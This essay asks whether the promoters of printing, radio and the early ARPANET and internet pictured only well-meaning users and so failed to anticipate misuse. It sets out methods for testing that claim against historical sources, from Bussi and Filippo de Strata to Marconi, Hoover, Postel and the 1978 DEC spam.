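# The idealized-user assumption: how well designers have anticipated the misuse of their technologies

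## What the idealized-user assumption claims and how it can be tested

The idealized-user assumption is the habit of designing a technology for the competent, well-meaning person one hopes will use it, while treating harmful users as rare or out of scope. For example, computer scientists created the methods behind deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated fakes of real people, and other people used those methods to spread disinformation. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists this outcome among research innovations that have "gone awry". It also cites an interview study in which contributors to open-source deepfake software felt unable to control how others used it.

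If the people behind print, broadcasting, the early web and social platforms all pictured decent users, they would all have predicted too little misuse, and AI developers may now be making the same error. Stories that fit this pattern are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the assumption explains them, because harm can follow an optimistic forecast for reasons unrelated to how anyone pictured the user.

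Misuse means the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, against the purpose its developer states. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define the misuse of AI in nearly the same way and give its driver as "The user is an adversary". They separate misuse from mistakes, from misalignment (where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and from structural harms that no single person or system causes. Of these four kinds of harm, a designer's false picture of the user can explain only misuse. For instance, to adapt their example of a mistake, an AI agent might burn out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, even if its operator had good intentions.

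### How designers come to picture users

Nobody can design an object without some idea of who will use it. Sociologists call this idea a user representation, whether or not the designers wrote it down.

The sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote an early study of how such ideas form, published as a chapter in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991). He drew on eighteen months of participant observation in a company that made microcomputers, and looked closely at the trials in which people tested the usability of its new machine. He argued that in building the computer the company was also "configuring" its user, by deciding who that user was and setting limits to what the user would be likely to do. According to *Of robots and humans* (Fischer, Östlund and Peine, 2020), the company organized the trials so that people would behave "correctly", meaning as the designers expected. Woolgar saw something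 similar in the sealed software disk whose wrapper tells buyers that by opening it they accept the maker's terms. A device like that steers cooperative people but has little effect on someone who has already decided to break the terms.

Madeleine Akrich, another sociologist of technology, argued in *The De-scription of Technical Objects* (1992) that designers "define actors with specific tastes, competences, motives, aspirations, political prejudices" and then build this prediction about the world into the object. She called the result a script. Like a film script, it gives parts to the users and to the object, though users may refuse or renegotiate theirs. Because Akrich's list includes motives as well as competences, the idealized user can be described as a script that gives the user good intentions, whereas door locks have always been designed with burglars in mind.

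Akrich also divided the sources of these pictures into explicit ones, such as market surveys and customer tests, and implicit ones, such as experts' opinions, earlier products and the designer's own experience. Relying on one's own experience is called "I-methodology", because designers treat their own preferences and skills as typical of users'. In *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn traced it through the design of a community network that opened in January 1994 to draw citizens into local politics and the wider public onto the internet.

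The founders of the Digital City wanted access for all. They installed public terminals, translated most of the software into Dutch and laid the system out as a town, with a post office and a town hall. But their own tastes came to shape the design. The main programmer had enjoyed discovering the internet by exploring it and thought others should have the same pleasure, so he added about six software packages to a simple menu program, and the keys had different functions in each package. The manual's writer said he had taught himself the system and then written down what he learned. In a survey that April, 9% of the users were women. Rommes and her co-authors argue that a system meant for everybody became one for people who had used a computer before, though none of the founders had chosen this. In *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004), Oudshoorn and two colleagues reached a similar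 conclusion from two networks, one public and one private.

These findings are about exclusion, and extending them to misuse is an inference. It is a natural one, because a designer who projects his own skills onto the user probably projects his own motives too, and few designers are fraudsters. Even as evidence of exclusion, the Amsterdam result is confounded. Men already owned most of the computers in the Netherlands, so some of the imbalance would have appeared whatever the founders had built.

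Other researchers thought Woolgar had credited designers with too much power. Mackay, Carne and colleagues (2000), in *Reconfiguring the user*, studied Rapid Application Development, a way of building computer systems that involves users throughout. They found that designers configured users, but that users and the designers' own organizations also configured the designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, trace the disagreement to method. Woolgar had studied what designers did and said about an imagined user, whereas Mackay's team had also followed the technology into use. Designers' statements are often the easiest evidence to collect, but researchers who test the idealized-user assumption with that evidence alone will tend to conclude that designers' idea of the user explains everything.

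Savolainen and Hyysalo, in *User Representations as a Design Resource*, go further and call the early critique too simplistic. They cite a review that found more than thirty types of source for user representations, of which the designer's own experience covers only a few. In their own case study, top managers at an industrial machinery manufacturer barred a design team from all contact with outside users to preserve secrecy. The team worked from earlier products, regulations, market studies and colleagues who had once done the customers' jobs, and the device earned excellent reviews in final testing. So a product can succeed even if its designers never meet its users. But in this case professionals were standing in for other professionals, and a company that wants to know what a swindler would do with its product does not usually employ former swindlers.

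### Foreseen, foreseeable, or neither

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action, meaning outcomes, good or bad, that the people acting had not foreseen. Most researchers today write "unintended" instead, which Do and colleagues explain obscures whether anyone foresaw the outcome. Every unanticipated consequence is unintended, but people can also anticipate an outcome without intending it. For example, a company may expect some customers to use its payment service for fraud, wish that they would not, and launch it anyway. Do and colleagues quote Parvin and Pollock, who complain that the looser word lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions".

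Among the harms that designers did not anticipate, some were foreseeable with reasonable effort and some were not. The idealized-user assumption is a hypothesis about the foreseeable ones only. It holds that designers could have seen the harm coming and failed to, because of the user they had in mind. Put that way, it contains three claims, and each of them can be false while the others are true:

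1. Designers pictured benign users.
2. The harm came from users they had not pictured.
3. A truer picture would have changed the design.

The claim that designers pictured only benign users is about what they believed before release, so the best evidence is dated private documents from that period. Interviews given years later are weaker evidence because later events change what people remember. Launch speeches and advertisements are also weaker, because sellers have reason to describe only pleasant customers. If an internal plan discusses a hostile user, the claim is false for that product, even if its publicity described only benign ones.

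To show that harm came from users the designers had not pictured, a researcher has to identify who caused it and compare them with the users the designers did picture. The match may be only partial. A swindler who buys advertisements on a platform, for example, is the paying customer its designers had in mind, but with a different motive. Akrich's list is useful here because it separates competence from motive, so a researcher can record that the designers were right about the first and wrong about the second. If ordinary users caused the harm through ordinary use, the claim that it came from users the designers had not pictured is false.

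The claim that a more accurate picture of users would have changed the design is the hardest to test, because it concerns something that did not happen. Knowing more about users does not always change what a team builds. Fischer and colleagues mention a companion robot for old people whose design was based more on stereotypes about age than on information from the people who tested it. They made nineteen visits to two robot laboratories over six months and concluded that engineers' daily tasks shape the users they imagine. If so, giving a team a description of an attacker (an "adversarial persona") may not change the design much unless the team's daily work also changes. The direct test is to give the description to some teams and not others, then compare their designs. If that is not possible, researchers can observe what designers do once they learn of the harm.

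Two explanations compete with the assumption. The first is that designers foresaw the harm, but profit, competition or the product's value to everyone else outweighed it. The second is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. We would expect different evidence depending on which of the three explanations is right.

| Explanation | What private records from before release should contain | What outsiders should have written at the time | What designers should do on learning of the harm |
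|---|---|---|---|
| Designers idealized the user | Plans about users' needs and skills, and no hostile user | Some specific warnings | Change the design fairly soon |
| Designers foresaw the harm and accepted it | Warnings or estimates, and a decision to proceed | Possibly warnings, possibly nothing | Change little until inaction becomes costly |
| Nobody could have foreseen the harm | No hostile user of the relevant kind | No specific warnings | Change the design once they understand the harm |

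Real cases will often mix ignorance and acceptance. A team under pressure to launch may avoid asking who could abuse the product because it suspects the answer, and this could reasonably be called either. A lack of warnings in the records is also ambiguous, since several people may have seen the problem and not dared to write it down. Do and colleagues cite an older book by Rob Kling on how employers' power over programmers can prevent any discussion of a product's ethical problems.

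Accepting a foreseen harm is not necessarily wrong. Kitchen knives are a reasonable product, even though their makers can foresee that some people will use them as weapons. The idealized-user assumption concerns errors of prediction, which are separate from bad decisions about which harms to accept.

### The arithmetic of rare misusers

Most users of most products mean no harm, so a designer who pictures a benign user is nearly always right about any particular person. The error appears only in the total. Over a year,

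expected harm = users × share who try × attempts each × success rate × harm per success.

The figures in this example are invented, only to show how the quantities behave. In a given year, one in 100,000 users of a product tries to do harm with it. Each of these people makes 20 attempts, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs a victim $10,000.

| | 10,000 users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
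| Expected misusers (1 in 100,000) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Expected attempts (20 each) | 2 | 200,000 |
| Expected successes (5%) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm ($10,000 each) | $1,000 | $100 million |

Harm per user is ten cents in both columns. A crude cost-benefit comparison would therefore find the product equally defensible at both sizes, although the people who lose $10,000 are not the ones who benefit from the service.

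How much the maker can learn from experience depends on the number of users. With ten thousand users, the chance that the product attracts no misuser during the year is about 90%. The maker sees no misuse and takes this as confirmation that the users are benign. The product would need about 69,000 users to have an even chance of attracting at least one misuser, far more than any team interviews or invites to a trial. With a billion users of the same kind, the same product has ten thousand victims a year if each successful misuse harms a different person.

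In the formula, the idealized-user assumption sets the share who try to zero. The error in the share is tiny, and its effect on the forecast depends almost wholly on the number of users. But a forecast can also be too low because a designer estimated the share quite well and never imagined a billion users. The founders of the Digital City planned a ten-week experiment with twenty modem lines; more than 3,500 people joined in the first week, and the organizers had to double the lines. Designers who misjudge growth will underpredict every effect of their product, good or bad, so an underprediction of misuse that comes from misjudged growth is not evidence about how they pictured the user.

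The formula also treats the share of people who attempt misuse as fixed, but a larger product offers more victims and so may attract more offenders. A larger company can also afford better defences, which would lower the success rate. It is unclear which effect is usually larger. Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Suppose that half the misusers in the example make one attempt and never succeed, while the other half make 39 attempts and succeed one time in ten. The averages are still 20 attempts and a 5% success rate, which multiply to one success per misuser, but the true figure is 1.95. If the more persistent misusers are also more skilled, an estimate from averages will be too low, in this case by almost half.

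A threat model, a written account of who might misuse a system and how, is partly an attempt to estimate these factors. Shah and colleagues want theirs to describe the most plausible pathways to harm and their "expected damages". They consider only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, which a developer cannot wait to observe before acting. For harms of that size, the last factor matters most, and a long record without incidents is little reassurance.

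### Counting the predictions that failed

A forecast of misuse can turn out in four ways. The counts below, which are again invented, describe a list of 1,000 possible harms from new technologies, of which 100 occurred.

| | Harm came | Harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| Designers predicted it | Hit: 60 | False alarm: 90 |
| Designers did not predict it | Miss: 40 | Correct rejection: 810 |

These designers missed 40% of the harms. Suppose a historian studies only the twenty most notorious ones. Unexpected harms tend to do more damage, because nobody had prepared for them, and they make better stories, so perhaps fifteen of the twenty are harms the designers missed. The historian will report that designers missed 75% of the harms, even though the book describes every case accurately.

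This is selection bias, and adding more famous disasters does not correct it. Even a fair sample of the harms that occurred would leave out the right-hand column, the possible harms that never happened. A pessimist who predicted all 1,000 harms would have a perfect record if judged by disasters alone, because he would have no misses, but he would also have 900 false alarms. Only 10% of his predictions would be right, compared with 40% (60 of 150) for the designers in the table. A fair test therefore needs both the share of actual harms that somebody predicted and the share of predictions that came true. Correct rejections, the harms that nobody predicted and that never happened, are less useful because their number has no natural limit and depends on who drew up the list.

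Successful prevention, like fame, makes the miss rate in the table look higher. Suppose that the designers had acted on twenty of their sixty correct predictions and that the safeguards worked. Those twenty harms would not have occurred, and the predictions would count as false alarms. That would leave 40 hits and 40 misses, raising the miss rate to 50%, even though the designers foresaw the same number of harms and prevented twenty of them.

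A statement should count as a prediction only if it is dated and specifies a kind of user and a kind of harm. "Bad people may abuse this" is true of nearly everything, so accepting it would count every failure to anticipate misuse as a success.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. It makes people more likely to conclude that designers should have foreseen a harm they missed, but it has little effect on whether the harm counts as a miss. For example, an investigator who knows the outcome will find the one memorandum in an archive that described it, and will pass over the forty others that described, just as urgently, things that never happened. The right memorandum may not have stood out to someone reading all forty-one before release.

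Researchers can address both biases by settling the sample before looking at the results. They can choose technologies by type and launch date, collect every dated prediction about them, and only then find out which harms occurred. Judges who do not know the outcome can rate how specific and plausible each warning was. This is difficult for old technologies such as radio, because most people know how they turned out, and so did the people who selected the documents that survive.

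## What the promoters of printing and broadcasting expected

The statements usually quoted about printing and early radio come from public sources such as prefaces, petitions, speeches and magazine interviews. Most of the speakers wanted something from their audience, and later writers have tended to repeat the most striking line without its context. Such statements can show which users a speaker chose to mention at the time, but they are poor evidence that he had never thought of others.

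### The admirers of printing

Johann Gutenberg, who developed printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1455, appears to have left no statement about his readers. Little is known about his life, according to The Morgan Library & Museum's *Who was Gutenberg*, and the detailed records concern his business ventures. In November 1455 the investor Johann Fust sued him over two enormous loans for a joint project called the "work of the books", which Bridwell Library's *Beginnings in Mainz* identifies as probably the first printed Latin Bible. Fust must have expected people to buy it, but there is no way to know whether Gutenberg assumed his readers would be benign.

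The hopeful picture of printing comes from churchmen and scholars, above all from Giovanni Andrea Bussi, bishop of Aleria in Corsica. Bussi edited texts for Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, two German clerics who ran a press in Rome. In December 1468 they published the letters of St Jerome with a preface in which Bussi told Pope Paul II that God had given Christendom a gift "which enables even the pauper to acquire books". (The English wording is the historian Rudolf Hirsch's, as quoted by History of Information.)

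Bussi also called printing a "holy art" when he reported that the late Cardinal Nicholas of Cusa, whose secretary he had been, had always wanted it to come to Rome. *Living in a World of Words* (Torch, 2024), a dissertation on the humanists (classical scholars) of Rome, quotes the Latin. Torch thinks the story may be true but may also have been meant to improve the cardinal's reputation.

As Torch points out, the preface was partly an advertisement, and in it Bussi asked the pope to protect the two printers. He gave a favourable figure of 80% for the fall in book prices. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, reports that printed books in Italy around 1470 cost about half as much as handwritten ones, though in one case from 1467 they cost only a fifth as much. In 1465 a copy of the *Catholicon*, a large Latin dictionary from a Mainz press, sold for as much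 as three scribes together earned in a year. By 1472 the cost of printing had bankrupted Sweynheym and Pannartz, and Bussi used another preface to ask the next pope, Sixtus IV, to rescue them.

The pauper also seems to have had little influence on what the firm printed. Bussi planned to print mostly classical, non-Christian authors in Latin, because humanists like himself wanted those books. The founders of Amsterdam's Digital City similarly planned a network for everybody but built one that suited people with their own tastes. Later printers in Rome evidently found other customers. Monfasani notes in *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988) that only about 12% of the books printed there before 1501 contained ancient authors, and that most of those came from the early years.

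Other admirers expected moral improvement as well as low prices. Alexander Lee describes several in *The war against printing*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. The friar Jacopo Filippo Foresti published a history of the world in 1483 to give ordinary people knowledge that only a few had possessed. Bernardino da Feltre, a Franciscan, thought God had shed so much light through print that nobody had an excuse for sin anymore. In all these statements, readers want to learn and become better by reading, and none of the admirers Lee describes mentions an author or printer who means harm. Their public praise therefore fits the claim that promoters pictured benign users, but these men were editors, authors and preachers, and none had designed the press.

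### What the critics of printing feared

Niccolò Perotti, archbishop of Siponto, also thought printing a great benefit to mankind, until he read Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny's *Natural History*. He then complained that men with little learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies, and proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar to supervise the texts printed in Rome. He had himself in mind for the post. History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship* dates the proposal to 1471 and describes a letter to the pope, but Torch dates the letter to 1470 and names Francesco Guarneri, another humanist in Rome, as the recipient.

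Monfasani considers Perotti's warning the earliest call for press censorship. Perotti wanted accurate texts, and Monfasani stresses that religion, morals and politics had nothing to do with it. In 1473 Perotti edited Pliny for the same press, and a fellow scholar, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places and cited four hundred printed copies as evidence. Perotti had correctly seen that with printing, one careless editor could spoil every copy at once. His warning does not count as a forecast of misuse, though, because careless editing is a mistake.

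Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar on the Venetian island of Murano, copied manuscripts himself. Between August 1473 and December 1474 he wrote to the Doge of Venice, Nicolò Marcello, and asked him to ban printing altogether. Venice had had a press for about five years, and its printers had already produced 176 editions. Delloso (2015), in *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, argues that this was the first attack on printing by any member of the Church, and counts the copyists' loss of income among Filippo's main concerns.

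According to Engelsberg Ideas, Filippo regarded printers as drunken foreigners who cared only for money. He expected their hasty work to fill books with errors, and people who could barely speak their own language to feel qualified to teach Latin from those books. He also thought printers would chase sales with bawdy books, including the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus, and that crude Italian translations of the Bible would lead the ignorant away from orthodox belief by tempting them to interpret scripture without a priest.

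Filippo was right about the errors in printed books. A wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid had appeared in Bologna two years before he began writing, and because it was the first in print, readers preferred it to a far better one published in Rome a few months later. Lee leaves open whether bawdy books corrupted anyone. Filippo's fear for the scribes was at least exaggerated, since patrons were still commissioning manuscripts decades after the first presses opened.

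Filippo's warning about the Bible was the best forecast of the three, because he identified a kind of user and a kind of harm more than forty years before the Reformation. The historian A. G. Dickens, quoted in the University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe*, estimated that Martin Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 probably sold well over 300,000 copies. But Filippo had worried about simple people misreading scripture at home, and Luther was a professor of theology who used the press to address them.

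Whether this was a harm at all also depends on who is judging. The Protestant historian Johann Sleidan took the invention of printing as proof that God had chosen the Germans for a special mission. A Catholic would count Filippo's forecast as correct, while Sleidan would have said that printing had delivered the enlightenment its admirers promised. Anyone counting predicted and unpredicted harms has to settle such disagreements first, and for printing that probably cannot be done to everyone's satisfaction. Few people today would dispute that witch trials were a harm, but none of these early critics seems to have warned of a book like the *Malleus maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches.

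The Doge did not ban printing. According to a commentary in Primary Sources on Copyright, Venice left the trade almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed a reviser of books, and even then it was mainly concerned with the quality of the texts. Venice's eventual policy was closer to what Perotti had wanted than to what Filippo had wanted.

### How the Church came to describe misuse

Authorities elsewhere moved faster. Monfasani reports that in 1478 the town fathers of Cologne sued to stop the distribution of a printed book that challenged their authority. The next year Sixtus IV, the pope Bussi had asked to rescue his printers, authorized the University of Cologne to police the industry.

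In an edict of 22 March 1485, Berthold of Henneberg, Archbishop of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, called printing a "divine art" but complained that "vain ambition or greed for money" had led some men to abuse it. He was objecting to the translation of religious books into German for common people. He argued that German was too poor a language to carry the meaning and that uneducated readers could not pick out the true sense. He therefore banned the printing and sale of translations that his censors had not approved, whether the translator acted in good faith or with evil designs.

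Rudolf of Scherenberg, the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg, had this edict printed. Kawohl describes him as one of the first rulers to use the press strategically. Rudolf had brought three printers to Würzburg to produce a uniform prayer book for his clergy, which appeared in 1479. He used printed broadsheets in a feud with a noble family. He could hardly have believed that only well-meaning people would publish. He valued the press because it let him control a text and distribute it widely, and his opponents could use it for the same purposes.

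Thirty years later the Church applied the principle everywhere. In the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*, a decree of 4 May 1515, Pope Leo X first praised printing because cheap books could produce learned men who would instruct unbelievers. He then said some printers were selling books that contained errors against the faith and attacks on prominent people's reputations. To keep a healthy discovery from "being misused for the opposite purposes", he forbade anyone to print a book without signed approval from both the local inquisitor and the bishop or his delegate. In Rome the approval had to come from the pope's vicar and the master of the sacred palace. Printers who disobeyed would have their books burned, pay a hundred ducats, be barred from printing for a year and be excommunicated.

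This is a fairly complete account of misuse, with a culprit, a safeguard and, in Berthold's version, a motive. But both Berthold and Leo described abuses that had already occurred, so their texts show that they learned from experience but reveal little about their foresight. Their more accurate picture of the misuser changed the rules for printing, but the new rules did not prevent the use the Church most feared, as Luther's 300,000 copies followed within five years.

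The admirers' public praise fits the claim that promoters expected benign users. By 1485 at the latest, the claim was not true for the Church authorities, and there is no evidence either way about the inventor.

### Marconi and the thieves of electricity

In October 1912 Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of the wireless telegraph, told an American magazine that a future "wireless era" would end war, "because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. Quoted alone, the remark suggests he believed that people who could talk to each other would not fight.

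In the full interview, *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912), Marconi used "wireless era" to mean a time, within two generations, when stations would send out power, heat and light without wires and even fertilize fields. Governments would own the power stations, the great corporations would disappear, and the result would be a "semi-socialistic state". He did not explain why this would make war ridiculous, and he listed military purposes among the possible uses of the waves. He also did not discuss broadcasting to the public. The line about war is therefore weak evidence of what the people who built broadcasting expected of it.

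Marconi did anticipate that some users might cheat the supplier. He noted that anyone who put up a receiving station might catch the energy and "easily steal it". He proposed tuning the waves so that only matching receivers could use them, having towns register receivers, and requiring every customer to use a meter, as with gas. He gave no such attention to people who might use wireless to hurt others.

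Marconi also had a system to sell. In the same interview he said it would make the existing telegraph cables useless and could send a word across the Atlantic for two or three cents instead of twenty-five. The journalist who reported his words "listened enraptured", and Marconi said he had never written a line for publication himself.

The clearest examples of the hope that better communication would bring peace came from journalists. In Rough Type's *Wireless 1.0*, Nicholas Carr draws on the historian Susan Douglas's study of how Americans greeted wireless in 1899. Newspaper and magazine writers suggested that it would make people more rational and prevent misunderstandings. Hundreds of thousands of amateurs then began using wireless and claimed to speak for "the people". In this early picture, everyone could send as well as receive. Douglas found that by the 1920s there were only a few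 senders and most of the public just listened.

### Listeners and the people who held the transmitters

That change altered who could misuse radio. Schwartz's *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* reports that 538 American stations were broadcasting to 1.5 million sets in 1923. A person can do almost no harm with a receiver, so in the formula for expected harm, the potential misusers are the 538 stations, and the listeners count toward the harm per success. Someone who assumed that every listener was decent and sensible could have been entirely right and still have badly underestimated the danger.

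Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce and later president, was the official responsible for American radio in these years. He opened the first national radio conference on 27 February 1922 with a speech that he quotes at length in *Radio Gets A Policeman*, a memoir from the 1950s. He told the conference that the public had an interest in who broadcast and what they broadcast. It was "inconceivable", he said, that the country should let such a possibility for news, entertainment and education be "drowned in advertising chatter". He also wanted a policeman for the airwaves who could detect those who "hog or endanger the traffic".

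Hoover regulated radio rather than designing it, and he did not assume that every broadcaster would behave well. Six months later, on 28 August 1922, a New York station charged $100 to advertise real estate on Long Island, in what American Heritage's *Radio Grows* calls perhaps the first commercial. By his own account, Hoover had opposed a government system like the British one because he thought free speech would be safer in private hands, and he saw advertising as the only way to pay for private stations. He had foreseen the chatter and accepted it for the sake of private broadcasting. To limit it, he suggested that sponsors name themselves briefly at the start of a programme and describe their goods only at the end, an idea he later called "foolish".

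Hoover's recollections call for some caution. In a 1945 radio address, which Schwartz summarizes, he said there were sixty stations at the end of 1921. In his memoir, he remembered 320 about six months after he took office in March of that year. The words he quotes from 1922 are better evidence of what he expected then than the reasons he gave thirty years later.

Promoters of radio praised the listener. In March and April 1929 the *Forum*, an American monthly, published two essays on whether radio was a blessing or a curse, and America in Class' *The Radio* reprints long excerpts from both. James Harbord, a retired general and president of the Radio Corporation of America, wrote in favour of radio. He reported that in the 1928 presidential campaign the candidates had spoken to an estimated thirty to forty million people, and the parties had spent about two million dollars on broadcasting.

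Harbord thought radio had removed "mob feeling" from politics. In his view, listeners could not see an orator's gestures and flashing eyes, and because each sat at home, "free from the contagion of the crowd", only the logic of the argument could move him. Harbord called radio the greatest debunking influence in American public life since the Declaration of Independence, and he expected it to promote lasting peace between nations.

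The villain of his essay is the demagogue, the "spellbinder" who whips up a crowd, and he gave a reason why radio would disarm such a man. The reason was wrong, or at least far too general, as the Nazi government's use of radio four years later suggests. He relied on an untested theory of how people listen, and describing the harmful speaker in more detail would not have corrected that error. He also had a strong incentive to believe the theory, because he headed a company that depended on radio.

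His opponent, the pulp novelist Jack Woodford, called radio "just another disintegrating toy" and expected it to die out. He complained about advertisers, bad jazz, trivial news and politicians who read ghostwritten speeches, and he joked that Americans were now in little danger of taking up thinking. Even a pessimist can miss serious misuse if he is worried about something else. Woodford had a low opinion of both broadcasters and listeners, but the worst misuse of radio he describes in these excerpts is boring or pestering the audience.

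According to APM Reports (2014), radio neither turned Americans into "anesthetized drones" nor created a new age of engaged citizenship. From the 1940s onward, social scientists argued about whether it changed voters' minds or only reinforced their existing views. Woodford's warning that thought would decline was mostly a false alarm, and the rational electorate Harbord expected never arrived. A count of failed warnings would leave out Harbord's error because he predicted a benefit.

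Marconi thought of thieves, Hoover of advertisers and frequency hogs, and Harbord of demagogues, so the unqualified claim that promoters of wireless and broadcasting pictured only benign users is false. The misusers they took seriously were mostly those who threatened something they were responsible for. Marconi's thieves would have cost the supplier money, and stations that strayed from their frequencies made Hoover's system unworkable. Similarly, Berthold was guarding doctrine and Perotti classical texts. The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on a handful of prominent men whose words happened to survive, but it would explain why people who could imagine bad behaviour left so much of it out.

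The rules that Hoover's conference adopted have a similar gap. According to Schwartz's list, they made the channels public property, left broadcasting to private companies, banned monopoly, and divided the wave bands to prevent interference. The ban on monopoly would have somewhat limited any one owner's power, but no rule on the list concerned whether what a station broadcast was true.

By the 1950s, Hoover's main worry about radio, apart from the commercials, was that lies told on air were hard to correct. He wrote that "there is no adequate answer to a lying microphone". A newspaper could print a correction for the same readers the next day, but a radio audience was never the same twice, and few people had the influence to get airtime for a reply. He added that radio lent itself to propaganda more easily than the press did, and that officials in power got most of the airtime. He still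 counted these among radio's "minor faults".

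## What the builders of the internet and the web expected

The builders of the internet left better evidence of their expectations than the promoters of radio did. From early on they circulated dated, numbered working notes called Requests for Comments (RFCs), in which they proposed standards and complained about problems. They wrote for colleagues and usually had nothing to sell, so the notes are closer to private records than prefaces or magazine interviews are.

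### A network of colleagues

The ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, was for official government business only. In May 1978 Mark Crispin, one of its users, wrote that it served "pretty much a select group of people" and that its mail was more like an interoffice memo than a trade journal. Brad Templeton includes the message in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*. A printed directory listed the network's users, and the network's managers knew which employer to call if someone behaved badly.

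In these conditions it was reasonable to rely on each host (a computer at one of the sites, where users had accounts) to identify its own users correctly. The receiving host had no way to check the name in a message's "From" field. Bob Thomas (1974), in *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail*, asked how a reader could be sure the name was authentic. He considered giving mail programs passwords but thought this impractical, partly because truly secure mail would need a password for each pair of hosts. He proposed that each host reserve certain connection points (sockets) for its authorized mail program. The receiving host would mark mail from those sockets as authentic.

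The mark would mean only that the sending host had identified the sender. Thomas left readers to judge how careful each host was, and noted that security-minded users were already doing so. His scheme depends on readers knowing the hosts by reputation. It fails once anybody can connect a computer, because a forger can then run the host that identifies him. Thomas had no method that avoided trusting the host. Three years later, Saltzer (1977) wrote in *On Digital Signatures* that the cryptographers Diffie and Hellman had "recently" suggested digital signatures.

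### Early warnings

Even earlier, Bob Metcalfe had warned in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (December 1973) that the ARPANET was open to intruders. Sites used to controlling physical access to their machines had not protected themselves against remote users, and many people chose passwords such as their initials. People could dial in by telephone without identifying themselves, and the phone numbers had spread to "a much wider audience than is thought or intended". Some of the callers had previously cheated the telephone company for fun. In the preceding weeks, intruders had crashed at least two major hosts, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained a privileged password on another.

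Metcalfe described a kind of user, their motive (the challenge of breaking in) and their route. He was partly reporting what had already happened, as the Archbishop of Mainz had been in 1485, but he also suspected that violations were increasing. At least some people around the ARPANET therefore recognized that not all users would be benign, and said so in writing while the network was still small.

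Junk mail also came up early. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* (2014) traces the first mention to a note of October 1973. Jon Postel's better-known warning, *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975), is about unwanted traffic between computers and, despite its title, does not mention advertising. Each host connected to the ARPANET through a small computer called an IMP and had to read every message addressed to it. Postel pointed out that a malfunctioning host could therefore flood another, using up its processor time and slowing the network. He wanted hosts to be able to tell their IMPs to refuse all messages from a source that was misbehaving or "simply annoying". A host could count the unwanted messages from each source and refuse the source once the rate passed a threshold.

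CircleID credits Postel with predicting local blacklists and rate limiting, which fairly describes the remedy he proposed. His note is weaker than Metcalfe's as a forecast of misuse, because Postel mainly blamed broken machines and did not mention anyone who would send junk for profit.

Postel called it "an open issue" how the network would let a computer refuse messages from particular sources. If the IMP (the network switch) beside the victim kept the list of refused sources, the unwanted messages would still cross the network. If the IMP beside the sender kept it, the messages would stop before crossing the network, but every IMP would have to maintain lists for distant hosts. Either way, one offender could get everybody at his site cut off. No such fix followed, probably in part because of these drawbacks and because it was easier to complain to somebody on a network of known sites.

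### The order of the internet's goals

The internet's designers then made a remedy like Postel's harder to build. David Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained that their fundamental goal had been to connect existing networks. Below it he listed seven others in order of importance:

1. Communication continues despite the loss of networks or gateways (the machines that join networks together).
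2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Different organizations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. The use of resources is accountable.

Clark's list of design goals does not include security. He put survival first because a military network might face a "hostile environment", but he went on to discuss lost equipment rather than abusive users. He put accountability last, but he mainly used the term to mean tracking who had used how much of the network, so the ranking doesn't necessarily show indifference to misconduct.

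The first goal had a large effect on how much the designers trusted users. If a gateway holds the record of a conversation between two hosts, the conversation is lost when the gateway fails. The designers therefore kept that record in the hosts and had the gateways only forward packets. Clark acknowledged that this placed more trust in the hosts, and that a badly programmed host could hurt the whole network. The designers had tolerated the risk because the first experiments involved only a few kinds of host software, which they could control. By 1988, Clark wrote, the problem had "occasionally surfaced in a serious way".

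Much of the trust in the internet's design was thus a side effect of making it robust, and designers who trusted users less might have made the same choice. But Clark was writing fifteen years after the first proposal, so his account is partly a recollection. Some people around him were working on security. In January of the same year, Linn (1988) published *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages that had come out of an official task force on privacy.

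### From one advertisement to most of the mail

The first well-known bulk email advertisement is dated 1 May 1978 and came from Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It invited people to two presentations in California of new computers. Thuerk and an engineer had the West Coast addresses typed in from the printed directory. The mail program accepted only 320 of them, and the rest ended up in the body of the message.

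The ARPANET's managers called this "a flagrant violation" and complained to Thuerk's boss. They did not propose a technical change, and said that they depended on the network's sponsors and on liaisons at each site to enforce the rules. Jake Feinler, who passed on their message, added in a personal note that users should support the policy themselves or they would be "saddled with controls". People knew about the misuse but chose to rely on good manners rather than a technical mechanism. This seems to have been sensible at first, since Templeton credits the policy with keeping significant spam away for many years.

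Thuerk was also an insider. His company sold computers to ARPANET sites, he had legitimate access, and he told Templeton decades later that he still did not think he had done anything wrong. The network's builders had expected users like him but not his motive. He signed the message with his own name, so a system that verified senders would have let it through.

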